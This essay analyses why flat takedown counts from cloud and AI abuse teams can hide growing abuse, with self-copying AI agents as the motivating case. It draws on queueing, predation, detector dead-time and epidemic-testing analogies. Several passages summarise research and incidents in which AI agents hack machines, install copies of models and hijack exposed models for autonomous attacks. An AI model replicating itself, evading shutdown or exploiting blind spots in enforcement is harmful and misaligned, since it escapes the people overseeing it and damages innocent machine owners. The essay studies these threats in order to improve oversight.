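# How saturated abuse enforcement makes flat takedown counts look like control

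## What a takedown count measures, and why it matters for self-copying AI

Companies that rent out computers or sell access to AI models set rules for how customers may use them, and most employ staff to enforce those rules. Such a cloud, hosting or AI service is a governed platform, and its enforcement staff are the abuse team. A workload is a program, or set of programs, that a customer runs on the provider's machines. The abuse team investigates suspicious workloads and suspends or deletes those that break the rules, such as ones that attack other companies' servers or mine cryptocurrency on machines paid for with a stolen credit card. Each suspension or deletion is a takedown, or removal. Some platforms publish their quarterly or yearly number of takedowns, and outsiders often have little other information about enforcement.

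Suppose a provider reports 360 takedowns every quarter for two years. The count could be flat because the problem isn't growing and the team has it under control. It could also be flat because the number of offenders doubled but the team had no time to handle more cases, because offenders got better at hiding, or because all the growth happened on machines the provider doesn't own. How much a reader can conclude depends on how a case comes to be counted.

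### From an alert to a line in a report

*Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, is a useful account of how providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) work. These providers rent out virtual machines and similar resources. The report draws largely on a year of meetings with a working group made up mostly of providers, and Microsoft paid for part of the project, so it is closer to the industry's description of its own practice than to an audit.

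Abuse enforcement has three parts: onboarding, detection and response. At sign-up, the provider compares details such as the customer's internet address, location, email domain and payment information, and asks for more if they are inconsistent. Someone might still pass these checks with a stolen card and a plausible name, rent a machine, and use it to probe other companies' servers.

Next, there must be an alert, a signal that a workload or account may be breaking the rules. It can come from an outsider's complaint or from the provider's own monitoring, which gives extra scrutiny to new accounts and to accounts that resemble ones already caught. The alert joins a queue that includes false alarms, and triage rules determine which alerts the team investigates first, later or never. If the team investigates this one, software and staff review the account's activity and decide what to do. Kelly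 and Saade list closer scrutiny, limits on the account, suspension and termination among the possible outcomes. Only suspension and termination are takedowns, so the count excludes an abusive customer who receives only a spending limit.

Finally, the provider records the takedown. If the person behind the account ran forty accounts and three hundred machines, the provider might record one removal, forty or three hundred, depending on its reporting convention (its rule for what to count, in which unit, on which date and under which label). Anthropic, for example, counted accounts when it described 832 bans for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026.

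Kelly and Saade describe attackers who set up accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) relates a case from Google's security teams in which a network of hijacked machines used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours, before the credentials were revoked. An abuse team with a three-day queue would have reached that case after it was over.

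Kelly and Saade point out that every confirmed case can be used to train the detection software, and that false positives can help too. Alerts that nobody reviews can't be used this way, so a long queue today may make detection somewhat worse later.

### The count as a product

The steps above turn into an identity:

published count = prevalence × share flagged × share of flagged cases investigated × share of investigated offenders confirmed × entries counted per removal

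Prevalence is the true number of offending workloads, found or not. For a quarterly count it has to take in every offending workload that ran at any point in the quarter, including the ones that lasted an afternoon. The three shares apply to real offenders only. False alarms don't appear in the formula, though they matter to it, because they use up investigators' time and so push down the share of real cases that anyone investigates. "Confirmed" here includes the removal that should follow. This share differs from the hit rate, which is the share of *all* completed investigations that confirm a violation: a team can recognise nearly every offender it looks at and still have a low hit rate, if most of what it looks at is innocent. (Removals made in error would add to a published count as well. The identity leaves them out.)

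All of this is true by definition, just as revenue is price times quantity. It shows that anyone who infers from a flat count that the problem is under control must assume that the four factors after prevalence all stayed constant. Strictly, only their product has to stay constant, but there is no particular reason to expect changes in four separate quantities to cancel out. People who make this inference rarely state the assumption, and readers can't check it from the count alone.

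Some invented figures show how different the situations behind one number can be.

| Situation | Offending workloads at the provider | Flagged | Investigated | Confirmed | Entries per removal | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 1 | 360 |
| Team out of hours | 2,000 | 50% | 40% | 90% | 1 | 360 |
| Offenders harder to see | 2,000 | 25% | 80% | 90% | 1 | 360 |
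| Growth elsewhere | 1,000, plus 4,000 on other machines | 50% | 80% | 90% | 1 | 360 |

The second row is saturation, where alerts arrive faster than the team can investigate them, so more investigators would help. The provider has evidence of this in its backlog of unopened alerts, even if it publishes nothing about it.

In the third row, adding investigators would not help, because the missing cases never became alerts. There is no backlog, so the team may look comfortably staffed. A member of Kelly and Saade's working group described something like this problem, saying that adversaries now spread their activity over several clouds and that "workloads are very light and hard to detect". Each provider sees only a part of the activity that looks ordinary by itself.

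The fourth row is outside the provider's reach. Kelly and Saade mention "bulletproof" hosts, companies that tolerate abuse that legitimate providers try to prevent. But machines can also go unpoliced without anyone intending it. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that the security companies SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models on one's own hardware. About half could carry out actions as well as generate text. Some of these servers presumably run on rented cloud machines, where the cloud provider might notice odd traffic, but no AI company is monitoring what the models do or has an account it could ban.

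Some of these situations are more likely than others to produce a flat line. Worsening detection would hold the count at 360 only if the share flagged fell each quarter by just enough to cancel the growth, which would be quite a coincidence. Saturation is a likelier cause, because a team that can complete only so many investigations will report roughly the same number of removals however many alerts are waiting. Growth elsewhere is also likelier, because the provider's own population really is flat. A long, steady count is therefore weak evidence of failing detection and better evidence that enforcement has reached capacity or that the growth is happening elsewhere, though the count would also stay steady if abuse were under control.

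### Why the question arises for self-copying agents

Most abuse grows about as fast as people can open or steal accounts. A self-copying AI agent, which can install and run copies of itself on other machines without a person doing it, would grow differently because each copy could make more. If every copy made one more each week and nobody removed any, ten copies would become more than ten thousand in ten weeks. Someone who misreads a flat takedown count might be wrong by a factor of two for ordinary abuse, but for self-copying agents the error would grow exponentially for as long as the count stayed flat. Removals would also be among the few public signs of how many copies there were, because nobody keeps a census of them.

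METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, set out the standard version of this worry in its 2024 rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the model as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. The paper also reports that Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. It adds that OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

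Test results moved in the opposite direction over the same years. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute that breaks replication into parts such as obtaining resources and persisting on a machine. They concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but could do many of the parts and were improving rapidly.

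A year later, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade showed that models could break into another machine, copy a model onto it, and start the copy, all in a single run. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) succeeded in 33% of runs, excluding those in which it refused. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no access to its own parameters and so installed a different model, succeeded in 81%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in 6%. In one demonstration, copies installed further copies in a chain across three new machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

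The targets were deliberately easy. Each had a single known type of weakness and no additional defences, and the experimenters had arranged for each copy to find its next target at a fixed name. Even so, for the larger open-weight model followed through several steps, success fell from 19% of runs at the first step to 9% and then 6%. The paper therefore shows that current models can perform every step, but it provides little evidence of how they would fare against maintained machines.

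One objection is that self-copying AI has too few machines to run on. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that today's smart models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. This seems right for frontier models. The objection is less persuasive for the 27-billion-parameter model that reached 33% in the Palisade tests, because it ran on a single data-centre graphics processor. Still, such processors are expensive, and many are in clouds that have abuse teams. If self-copying agents need them, takedown counts at governed platforms would at least cover places where the agents are likely to run.

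In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team asked whether self-copying AI would go on needing data centers. In its experiment, a very large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, spread from machine to machine across a small test network and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, and the model it installed on the machines was much smaller. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains, the models that fit on cheap consumer devices can't yet complete the sequence. The researchers expect this to change as the gap narrows. They also expect such a worm to take days per copy and to be hard to stamp out because it would have no central switch, according to the AFP story in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), which also quotes an outside academic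 cautioning that nobody had independently verified the work. If the gap did close, the population could run on television boxes and kitchen appliances, which no cloud provider's takedown count would cover, and the fourth row of the table would describe it better than the second.

### What people have seen outside tests

Symantec's Threat Hunter Team found the closest thing to a self-spreading AI agent on the open internet through a honeypot, a decoy system put online for attackers to find. The honeypot looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026 an attack tool sent it a complete set of working instructions, apparently misidentifying it as a real model, and Symantec published its analysis on 21 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the instructions directed any model that received them to look for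 new targets, break in, steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners and reinfect compromised systems, for up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The tool was also built to find more exposed models and leaked keys, which could run the next round of attacks at someone else's expense. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's description of "a design meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next".

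This recruitment differs from self-copying in the sense above because the tool borrows models that are already running and doesn't carry one along. The difference may not matter much for counting, since the number of machines the tool directs could grow either way. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) notes that by working through strangers' models, the operators also avoid the bans that an AI provider would impose on their own accounts. Because those bans never happen, they don't add to takedown counts.

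There is little evidence of how far the tool got, and some headlines went well beyond it. The honeypot recorded the instructions but never carried them out. It logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that total includes all visitors, most of whom were scanning for open AI services or trying stolen keys. TechRadar points out that Symantec didn't say how many attackers were behind the traffic or how many victims the tool had compromised. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, a short Russian item that draws on The Register, reports that the researchers said they had no evidence of its use in real large-scale attacks.

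People also wrote its instructions, named the autonomous setting "Skynet" mode and stood to collect the proceeds. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* likewise describes three human operators, who took over decoy AI servers between March and May 2026 to power hacking tools and, in one case, to help reverse-engineer a website. In November, Google's analysts reported attackers whose software found and exploited weaknesses without a human in the loop, in their words for the first time. The software was autonomous within the attack, but an operator had chosen the aim and set up the server, and Help Net Security mentions no self-copying. Even in the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models got out of an internal test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, sceptics stress that the agents were pursuing a goal people had set.

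By December 2026 nobody had publicly documented an AI agent that copied itself from machine to machine outside a test and kept going. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's story *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* paraphrased Anthropic as stressing in October that fully autonomous self-replicating AI did not yet exist. This zero is a published count too, and the same factors can make it differ from the true number. It's probably better evidence than a steady 360 would be, because a first confirmed case would attract wide attention and security companies have a strong commercial reason to announce one. But it could miss a copy on a machine that no abuse team watches, or a copy on a governed platform that looks from outside like a cryptocurrency miner, which a busy investigator would remove and log as a miner.

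## How a fixed investigation capacity flattens the count

An abuse team can run out of hours long before it runs out of alerts. Suppose a provider employs 10 analysts who each spend 30 hours a week on cases, with the rest of the week going to meetings and training, and suppose an average case takes 1.5 hours. Then

capacity = analysts × case hours per analyst ÷ hours per case = 10 × 30 ÷ 1.5 = 200 investigations a week

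All the figures for this team are hypothetical. The formula includes only staff, hours and case length, so if the number of offenders doubles, the team still completes 200 investigations.

A team working at its limit completes a constant number of investigations, but its takedown count can still vary. That count also depends on how many of the alerts the team opens turn out to be real, which can change a good deal while the team stays equally busy.

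### Three teams with the same hours

Let T be the number of alerts each week that point to a real violation, and B the number of false alarms. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every investigation of a true alert ends in one removal and one entry in the published count, and that alerts left unopened at the end of the week expire. Assume also that this week's removals don't affect next week's T, although this is wrong for self-copying agents. T starts at 50 a week and doubles six times, to 3,200.

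Under perfect triage, analysts always open the true alerts first, so removals equal the smaller of T and 200. They rise one for one with T until T reaches 200, then stay at 200 however much higher T goes.

A second team opens 200 alerts a week in random order, and the false alarms stay at 800 a week. If there are T true alerts a week, the hit rate is T/(T + 800), so the team makes 200 × T/(T + 800) removals a week.

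A third team also works in random order, but its false alarms grow in proportion to its true alerts, at 16 to 1. This might happen if the provider's whole customer base is growing, or if the provider keeps loosening its detection rules to catch more offenders. The hit rate stays at 1 in 17, so 200 investigations yield about 12 removals whatever T is.

| True alerts a week | Perfect triage | Random order, 800 false alerts | Random order, 16 false alerts per true one |
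|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 22 | 12 |
| 200 | 200 | 40 | 12 |
| 400 | 200 | 67 | 12 |
| 800 | 200 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,600 | 200 | 133 | 12 |
| 3,200 | 200 | 160 | 12 |

In every row, the middle team has more alerts than it can open, yet its removal count keeps rising down the table. Saturation therefore doesn't guarantee a flat count, but it does make removals grow more slowly than T. When T rises 64-fold, removals rise less than 14-fold. The effect gets stronger as T grows. The first doubling of T raises removals by 89%, while the last raises them by 20%, which a reader of the provider's report could easily mistake for a modest increase in abuse.

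Given the same stream of alerts, better triage makes the line flatter once the team is at capacity. The perfect-triage team in the table catches more offenders than the others at every level of T, but it has no false alarms left for additional true alerts to displace. A team with poor triage spends many of its hours on false alarms, so when true alerts become more common, they take up some of those hours and the count rises.

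Real teams presumably fall between perfect and random. If a screening rule discarded nine tenths of the 800 false alarms before anyone opened them, and the team took the rest in random order, removals would be 167 a week at T = 400 and 195 at T = 3,200. An eightfold rise in offending would appear as a 17% rise in removals. Spread over a couple of years of quarterly reports, that rise would look like a flat line with some drift.

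The third team's line is flat for another reason. There is no displacement, and the hit rate stays constant. This is the worst of the three situations, since at T = 3,200 the team opens about 0.4% of its true alerts. It also gives a reader the least warning, because the count has been 12 from the start, with no earlier rise for comparison.

A fixed capacity can also hide a real improvement from outsiders. If T fell from 3,200 to 400, the perfect-triage team would still remove 200 a week.

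### When alerts wait instead of expiring

Many teams keep unopened alerts, at least for a while, so the backlog grows each week by the number of new alerts minus the number the team can investigate. If 50 true and 800 false alerts arrive each week and the team can investigate 200, the backlog grows by 650 a week and reaches 33,800 after a year.

Waiting times grow even when nothing about the problem changes. If the team takes the oldest alert first, a new alert waits until the backlog ahead of it clears. The wait in weeks is the size of that backlog divided by 200. An alert that arrives after 12 weeks waits 39 weeks, and one that arrives at the end of the first year waits 169 weeks, more than three years.

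The published count also goes out of date. After a year of this, analysts are opening alerts from around week 12. If the number of true alerts had doubled in week 12, removals would not begin to reflect it until about week 51. Attackers would also have abandoned some of the accounts behind those old alerts, so the team could confirm and remove a smaller share of real offenders as the queue lengthened.

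A team that takes the newest alert first avoids the delay but never reaches the older ones. Although the team doesn't delete those alerts, the effect on the count is the same as letting them expire, so the three cases in the table describe such a team fairly well.

A backlog can also keep a team busy after the problem has shrunk. If arrivals dropped to 100 a week once 33,800 alerts had piled up, the oldest-first team would have to work at full capacity for 338 weeks to clear the backlog.

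Waiting times start to climb before the team reaches capacity. If alerts arrive at random and case lengths vary widely around 1.5 hours, standard queueing formulas give an average wait for a team of ten analysts of about 20 minutes at 160 alerts a week, two and a half working hours at 190, and about a week at 199. Over the same range, completed investigations rise only from 160 to 199 a week, then level off at 200, so the count doesn't reveal how sharply the delay is growing.

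### The same curve in predators

The same mathematics appears in ecology. Holling (1959), in *Some Characteristics of Simple Types of Predation and Parasitism*, examined how the number of prey one predator eats depends on prey density, a problem left over from his study of small mammals that eat sawfly cocoons. He based his answer on the predator's time. Dawes and Souza (2013), in *A derivation of Holling’s type I, II and III functional responses*, give the argument in a couple of lines, and it applies almost word for word to the random-order team.

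A predator has H hours. It spends S of them searching, and finds prey in proportion to the search time and to the prey density X, so the number eaten is

Y = a × S × X

where a is a discovery rate. Each catch also costs b hours of handling, during which the predator can't search. So S = H − bY. Putting this into the first equation and solving for Y gives

Y = aHX ÷ (1 + abX)

When prey are scarce, the denominator is close to 1, and catches rise in proportion to prey. When prey are abundant, Y approaches H ÷ b, the number of prey that would take the predator's entire day to handle.

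For the abuse team, H is 300 analyst hours and b is 1.5 hours, so the ceiling H ÷ b is 200, as in the capacity formula. Search time corresponds to the hours analysts spend on false alarms. Analysts who review alerts in random order find T true alerts for every 800 false ones, and each false one takes 1.5 hours, so the discovery rate is 1 ÷ (1.5 × 800). With these values, Holling's equation becomes 200 × T/(T + 800), which is the formula for the middle team.

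Dawes and Souza count everything a predator does apart from searching as handling, including reproduction. It makes sense to define handling the same way for analysts, because writing up the case, notifying the customer and answering the appeal all take hours in which nobody opens a new alert.

The perfect-triage case also has an ecological counterpart. Holling's simplest type of predator has no handling time, so its catch rises linearly with prey density, and the usual version limits the catch to the smaller of aHX and some maximum. *Explosive Transitions in Epidemic Dynamics* (Börner, Schröder and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form for quarantine. Its model removes infected people at a rate proportional to their number until removals reach a fixed capacity, then removes a constant number per day even as the infected pool grows.

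In Holling's third type, the curve steepens before it levels off. Ecologists often attribute this to learning, because a predator that meets a kind of prey more often gets better at finding it. Abuse teams could plausibly improve in a similar way, since confirmed cases help to train the detection software. The takedown count could then rise faster than the abuse at first, and when it levelled off, enforcement might appear to be succeeding even though the team had only reached its capacity.

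NIMBioS's teaching page *TYPE II FUNCTIONAL RESPONSE* lists two of the assumptions behind Holling's equation for students to question: the attack rate and handling time don't depend on prey density, and the predator doesn't noticeably reduce the number of prey. The second is the assumption made above, that T comes from outside. The first means that a full inbox doesn't change how quickly an analyst can work, which is doubtful. Physicists have a model of what happens when that first assumption fails.

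### Counters that level off and counters that go quiet

After a radiation counter registers a particle, it cannot register another for a short interval, called its dead time, and it does not count particles that arrive during that interval. *Dead time and count loss determination for radiation detection systems* (Patil, 2010) reviews the causes. In a Geiger-Müller tube, a gas-filled detector, each event leaves slow-moving positive ions around the central wire. These ions distort the electric field, and until they drift away, a new particle produces a weak pulse or none. The dead time of such tubes is typically hundreds of microseconds.

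There are two classical models. In the first, the counter is blind for a fixed time τ after each count, and whatever arrives in that time makes no difference. *Multiple hits in wire chambers and other particle detectors* (2007) gives the relationship between the true rate n and the recorded rate m as

n = m ÷ (1 − mτ), or, rearranged, m = n ÷ (1 + nτ)

This is Holling's equation again, with dead time τ in place of handling time, so the ceiling is 1/τ. A tube with a dead time of 200 microseconds can never record more than 5,000 counts a second, and near that limit the reading depends almost entirely on the dead time rather than the radiation. In the same way, the perfect-triage team's 200 removals a week measure its staff hours and case length.

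Physicists who know τ can use the first version of the equation to recover the true rate from the recorded one. The middle team's formula can also be rearranged, giving T = 800 × removals ÷ (200 − removals), but this requires both the number of false alarms and the capacity, and providers rarely publish either. The estimate also becomes unreliable as removals approach 200 a week, where it would be most valuable. At 190 removals the formula gives T = 15,200, and at 195 it gives 31,200, so five extra removals, which could come from one analyst having a good week, roughly double the estimate. For the other two teams, T can't be recovered once it exceeds 200, because every higher value produces the same count.

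In the second model, each particle that arrives during the dead time restarts it. The counter recovers only after a quiet interval of at least τ, and at high rates such intervals become rare. The recorded rate is then

m = n × exp(−nτ)

which rises, peaks when n = 1/τ, and falls towards zero. Physicists call such counters paralyzable. With a dead time of 200 microseconds the peak is about 1,840 counts a second. A reading of 1,500 a second could mean that roughly 2,500 particles are arriving each second, or that nearly 9,000 are. At 50,000 particles a second the counter would record about two.

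Sources differ on which real counters behave like this. *Fundamental Bounds and Efficient Estimation for Dead-Time-Constrained Event Detection* (2026) describes the paralyzable model as particularly important for Geiger-Müller tubes. But *Measurement and Application of Paralysis Factor for Improved Detector Dead-Time Characterization* (Patil and Usman, 2009) places counters on a scale from 0 (the first model) to 100% (fully paralyzable). It estimates only about 5% for a Geiger-Müller counter, against 50 to 77% for a germanium detector. *241 detector overload*, a technical note from the instrument maker Ludlum Measurements, describes Geiger-Müller and scintillation detectors (which count flashes of light) whose count rate drops in a strong field until the instrument seems dead.

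These accounts may be compatible. Ludlum Measurements attributes the drop to pulses that become too small for the instrument to detect, rather than to a dead time that keeps restarting. A tube could therefore have a low paralysis factor at ordinary rates and still register few or no pulses in a very strong field. The effect is real in either case, and Patil uses it for measurement by placing a short-lived, very intense source in front of a detector and watching the reading rise to a peak as the source decays, then fall.

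The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 86-22* (1986) describes a radiation survey meter that could understate a dangerous field. The meter had software to correct for dead time and a warning that came on when the count rate passed a set level, which was supposed to happen at about 80 roentgens per hour, already a dangerous level. The manufacturer had found that some tubes never reached that count rate, so a user could stand in a field considerably above 80 and see a reading below 80 with no warning. Its suggested precautions included checking that the warning came on below 100 and not using the probe above 50.

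A provider could make the same mistake by setting an alert for more than 250 removals a week. A team that can investigate only 200 cases a week will never trigger it unless single cases start to produce several removals. Ludlum Measurements describes a remedy for saturated detectors that suggests a better signal. The current through such a detector keeps increasing while the count falls, so a separate circuit can use the current to detect the overload. The obvious equivalent for an abuse team is the size of its queue.

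### A team slowed by its own queue

Each alert takes time even if it never becomes a case, because someone has to glance at it to decide whether to open one. Suppose this takes three minutes per alert for the earlier team with 800 false alarms a week and random selection.

| True alerts a week | All alerts | Hours left after sorting | Investigations | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 850 | 257.5 | 172 | 10 |
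| 100 | 900 | 255 | 170 | 19 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 250 | 167 | 33 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 240 | 160 | 53 |
| 800 | 1,600 | 220 | 147 | 73 |
| 1,600 | 2,400 | 180 | 120 | 80 |
| 3,200 | 4,000 | 100 | 67 | 53 |

As alerts increase, the number of removals rises and then falls. The team removes 53 offenders a week at both 400 and 3,200 true alerts. At 6,000 alerts a week, sorting would use up all 300 hours and removals would stop. A published series of 53, 73, 80, 53 would look much like a wave of abuse that enforcement had dealt with.

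Alerts kept in the queue can reduce removals even when the number of offenders stays the same, because waiting alerts take up staff time. Complainants write again, customers ask what is happening, and managers order reviews of the oldest cases. If each waiting alert took one minute a week, a backlog of 18,000 would use all of the team's time. With 50 true and 800 false alerts arriving each week, an empty queue would reach that size in about 24 weeks, and removals would fall from 12 a week to none.

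In practice, a manager would delete the old alerts or stop the reviews well before that point, so total paralysis is unlikely to last. But a growing queue that takes a tenth or a fifth of everyone's time seems quite ordinary, and it is enough to turn a slowly rising count into a flat one.

### How fixed is capacity?

The argument so far assumes that the 200 stays fixed. Economists have made and defended the same assumption about enforcement. In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) observe that tax inspectors, regulators and police forces depend mainly on human employees, whose numbers "cannot be increased at short notice". For example, a tax inspector who has promised to audit every return claiming more than $100,000 in deductions can't keep that promise if an unusually large number of people claim that much. They say most earlier formal models ignored this constraint and let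 the authority investigate everyone its rules picked out.

The paper offers this as a reasonable description of most enforcement bodies and builds a theoretical model on it, so it is not a measurement of how staffing responds to workload. It also concerns the short run, and the length of that period is important because takedown reports come out quarterly or yearly.

Within a week or two, a team can add capacity mainly through overtime. If the ten analysts went from 30 case hours to 40, capacity would rise by a third, from 200 to 267. If alerts were doubling every quarter, that increase would cover a little over five weeks of growth, and people can't work overtime indefinitely.

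Analysts can also hurry. Cutting the average case from 1.5 hours to one raises capacity from 200 investigations to 300, but rushed analysts miss more offenders. If careful analysts confirm 90% of the real offenders they investigate and rushed ones confirm 60%, then 200 careful investigations of true alerts produce 180 removals, and so do 300 rushed ones. The count stays the same even though capacity has risen by half.

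Hiring takes months and may lower output at first. If two of the ten analysts stop casework to train five recruits, capacity drops to 160 until the recruits are ready, then rises to 300. An outsider would see removals dip and then almost double, even though offending had not changed. In all three cases in the first table, a saturated team that grows by half removes about 50% more offenders, provided enough true alerts are waiting. Over several years, a saturated team's count therefore largely follows its budget.

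Saturation is a weaker explanation for very long plateaus, because a count that stays level for eight quarters needs both a full queue and a team whose size and speed hardly changed in two years. A team can stay that steady under a hiring freeze, for instance, or when managers see no reason to expand a team whose results look stable. A provider's staffing history would help to test this. If the abuse team doubled while removals stayed level, a simple shortage of hours is a poor explanation, and it becomes more likely that the queue slowed the team down or that abuse really fell.

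Hiring also can't keep up with some kinds of growth. At T = 3,200, the perfect-triage team would need 160 analysts to investigate every true alert. The third team would need 2,720, because it would have to open 54,400 alerts to find the same offenders. Automation can raise capacity much faster than hiring can, but it makes some mistakes that a person would have caught.

Bulk removals are the most serious challenge to the model. An analyst who notices that one stolen card paid for forty accounts can close all forty in a single case, so a limit on investigations doesn't put a firm limit on removals. If the perfect-triage team spends two of its 200 weekly investigations on rings of 100 accounts each, it reports 398 account removals. If the rings double in size, it reports 598, so the count reflects part of the problem's growth. A provider's account counts should therefore vary more than its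 case counts would, and a very smooth series of account removals is a reason to ask whether the team handles rings at all.

This matters especially for self-copying agents, because their copies may be alike. If the copies share the same files or contact the same addresses, one good investigation might let a provider find and delete thousands, and the number of analysts would hardly matter. That is reasonable to expect for crude agents, but less so if the copies alter themselves, look like normal AI workloads from outside, or run on machines the agents have broken into, as they did in Palisade's tests. Those machines belong to customers who have done nothing wrong. Shutting down a thousand of them at once could take a thousand businesses offline, so a careful provider would want a person to look at each one first. At 1.5 hours a case, that would take the whole team five weeks.

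## Disease testing as a record of false plateaus

In the spring of 2020, a shortage of tests limited American laboratories much as a shortage of analyst hours limits a saturated abuse team. Epidemics are useful for studying this problem because researchers can later check disease counts against deaths and hospital records.

Van Savage, of UCLA's medical school and the Santa Fe Institute, explained the reasoning in a short note for the institute. He estimated that US laboratories could process about 150,000 COVID-19 tests a day and that about 20% came back positive, which gives about 30,000 new detected cases a day. If testing capacity and the positive rate stay the same, the daily count varies only by chance and with the number of tests completed, whatever the epidemic does.

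Savage simulated two epidemics in which infections grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, every eight days. One kept growing for 160 days and the other levelled off on day 125. By day 160, the first had roughly 80 times as many new infections a day as the second, yet the simulated counts looked alike, and both appeared to flatten.

All of this depends on the 20% staying constant. Savage thinks it might because tests went mainly to people with symptoms, so the figure measured the share of coughs and fevers due to COVID-19, which could stay fairly constant as the disease spread. This is the same situation as the hypothetical team whose false alarms grew in step with its true ones. But it's hard to see why other illnesses would grow as fast as a virus that spreads exponentially. Suppose 20 of every 100 sick people have COVID-19. If COVID-19 cases double and everything else stays the same, 40 of 120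 have it, so a third of tests come back positive and 150,000 tests find 50,000 cases. After another doubling, the same number of tests finds 75,000. For the count to stay flat, something else has to grow too, such as the number of worried people with ordinary colds who ask for a test.

Savage reported that the share of positive tests had changed little, even as testing grew. That fits an epidemic that had levelled off at least as well as one that was growing rapidly but undetected. In August 2021, he described the note as a warning about what might have been happening, and offered no evidence that the April plateau had been false.

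### A plateau exactly at the limit

Navas and Vergara-Hermosilla (2020), in *On the dynamics of the Coronavirus epidemic and the unreported cases*, a paper on Chile, give a more general reason to distrust a plateau in reported cases. If reported cases stay just below the number that a health service would expect to find in a given period with all its testing capacity in use, either the epidemic has levelled off or the tests are missing people. They accept that nobody can tell which from the count alone, but consider it very unlikely that an epidemic would happen to level off at exactly the number the laboratories can find.

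They then work out what follows if it hasn't levelled off. Take the length of the illness as the unit of time, and let c be the reported cases and C all cases. People who test positive go into quarantine, and each infects R others on average. People whose infection nobody has detected carry on as usual and infect a larger number, R̂. So

C in the next period > R × c + R̂ × (C − c)

If R is at least 1 and the reported count stays between U − v and U, repeating this step n times gives

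hidden cases after n periods ≥ R̂ⁿ × (hidden cases now − v ÷ (R̂ − 1))

Suppose the count stays between 980 and 1,000, there are initially 500 hidden cases, and each undetected person infects 1.3 others. After ten periods there would be at least 5,900 hidden cases, even though the count had barely changed.

The algebra shows how badly the count misleads if the epidemic is still growing, but it gives no reason to believe that it is. The argument for growth therefore depends on how unlikely a real plateau would be to fall so close to the testing limit, and that coincidence is less improbable than it sounds. A government might impose a lockdown because its laboratories can't cope, which could stop the epidemic near the limit. Or a health service might stop buying tests once it has enough, so that capacity settles just above the number of cases. The second possibility seems quite likely for abuse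 teams, since a manager who hires only until the queue clears will have a team that is always close to its limit.

Navas and Vergara-Hermosilla advise a large increase in testing whenever a plateau appears, and say that if positive cases then jump, the plateau was most likely false. A jump would show that the tests had been missing people, but not that the epidemic was growing. Cases would also jump if infections were steady at 5,000 a day and the laboratories had been finding only 1,000 of them. Finding out whether the epidemic is growing requires a second count some weeks later, with the same expanded testing.

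### Who gets the scarce tests

When tests are scarce, health services choose whom to test, and how they choose affects what the case count measures. In *Assaying Large-scale Testing Models to Interpret COVID-19 Case Numbers*, Besserve, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2020) give each person a risk score based on things like symptoms and contact with a known case. In their model, laboratories test everyone above a cut-off score and nobody below it. The paper distinguishes three regimes by what sets the cut-off.

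| Regime | Who gets a test | What the case count follows |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted testing | Everyone above a fixed score, however many there are | Prevalence |
| Limiting factor | The highest scores first, until the tests run out | Prevalence × number of tests |
| Saturating testing | People with lower and lower scores, as tests become plentiful | Prevalence × a number that grows more slowly than tests |

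"Saturating" here means a surplus of tests that each find less, which is nearly the opposite of saturation in an abuse team. An overloaded team instead resembles the limiting-factor regime. But even in that regime, the count rises with prevalence if the number of tests is fixed, which contradicts Savage's constant 30,000.

Besserve and colleagues compared the regimes by how well each predicted deaths. They used each one to estimate prevalence from case and test numbers, applied the known delay between infection and death, and compared the result with recorded deaths in 66 countries. The limiting-factor model did clearly better than the adapted one, and a version that allowed for less productive tests at high volumes did better still. Data from 40 US states gave the same ranking. So for much of 2020, case counts depended on the supply of tests as well as on the disease.

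Across countries, the proportional rule was accurate to within a factor of two only between about 38 and 1,700 daily tests per million people. It must also fail when nearly every test is positive. *Course of the first month of the COVID 19 outbreak* reports that the positive share in New York State climbed past 70% in March 2020 even though testing was expanding. At 70%, a fixed number of tests can find at most 43% more cases, however fast the disease spreads. A false plateau of Savage's kind is much more plausible at that point than at 20%.

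### When more testing looks like more disease

The clearest error that Besserve and colleagues found in real data was exaggerated growth rather than a false plateau. In the 13 countries they examined around the first lockdowns, case counts before lockdown grew at a median rate of 0.20 a day, which means doubling every three and a half days. Correcting for the growth in testing lowered the rate to 0.07, or doubling about every ten days, so much of the apparent growth came from laboratories expanding their testing.

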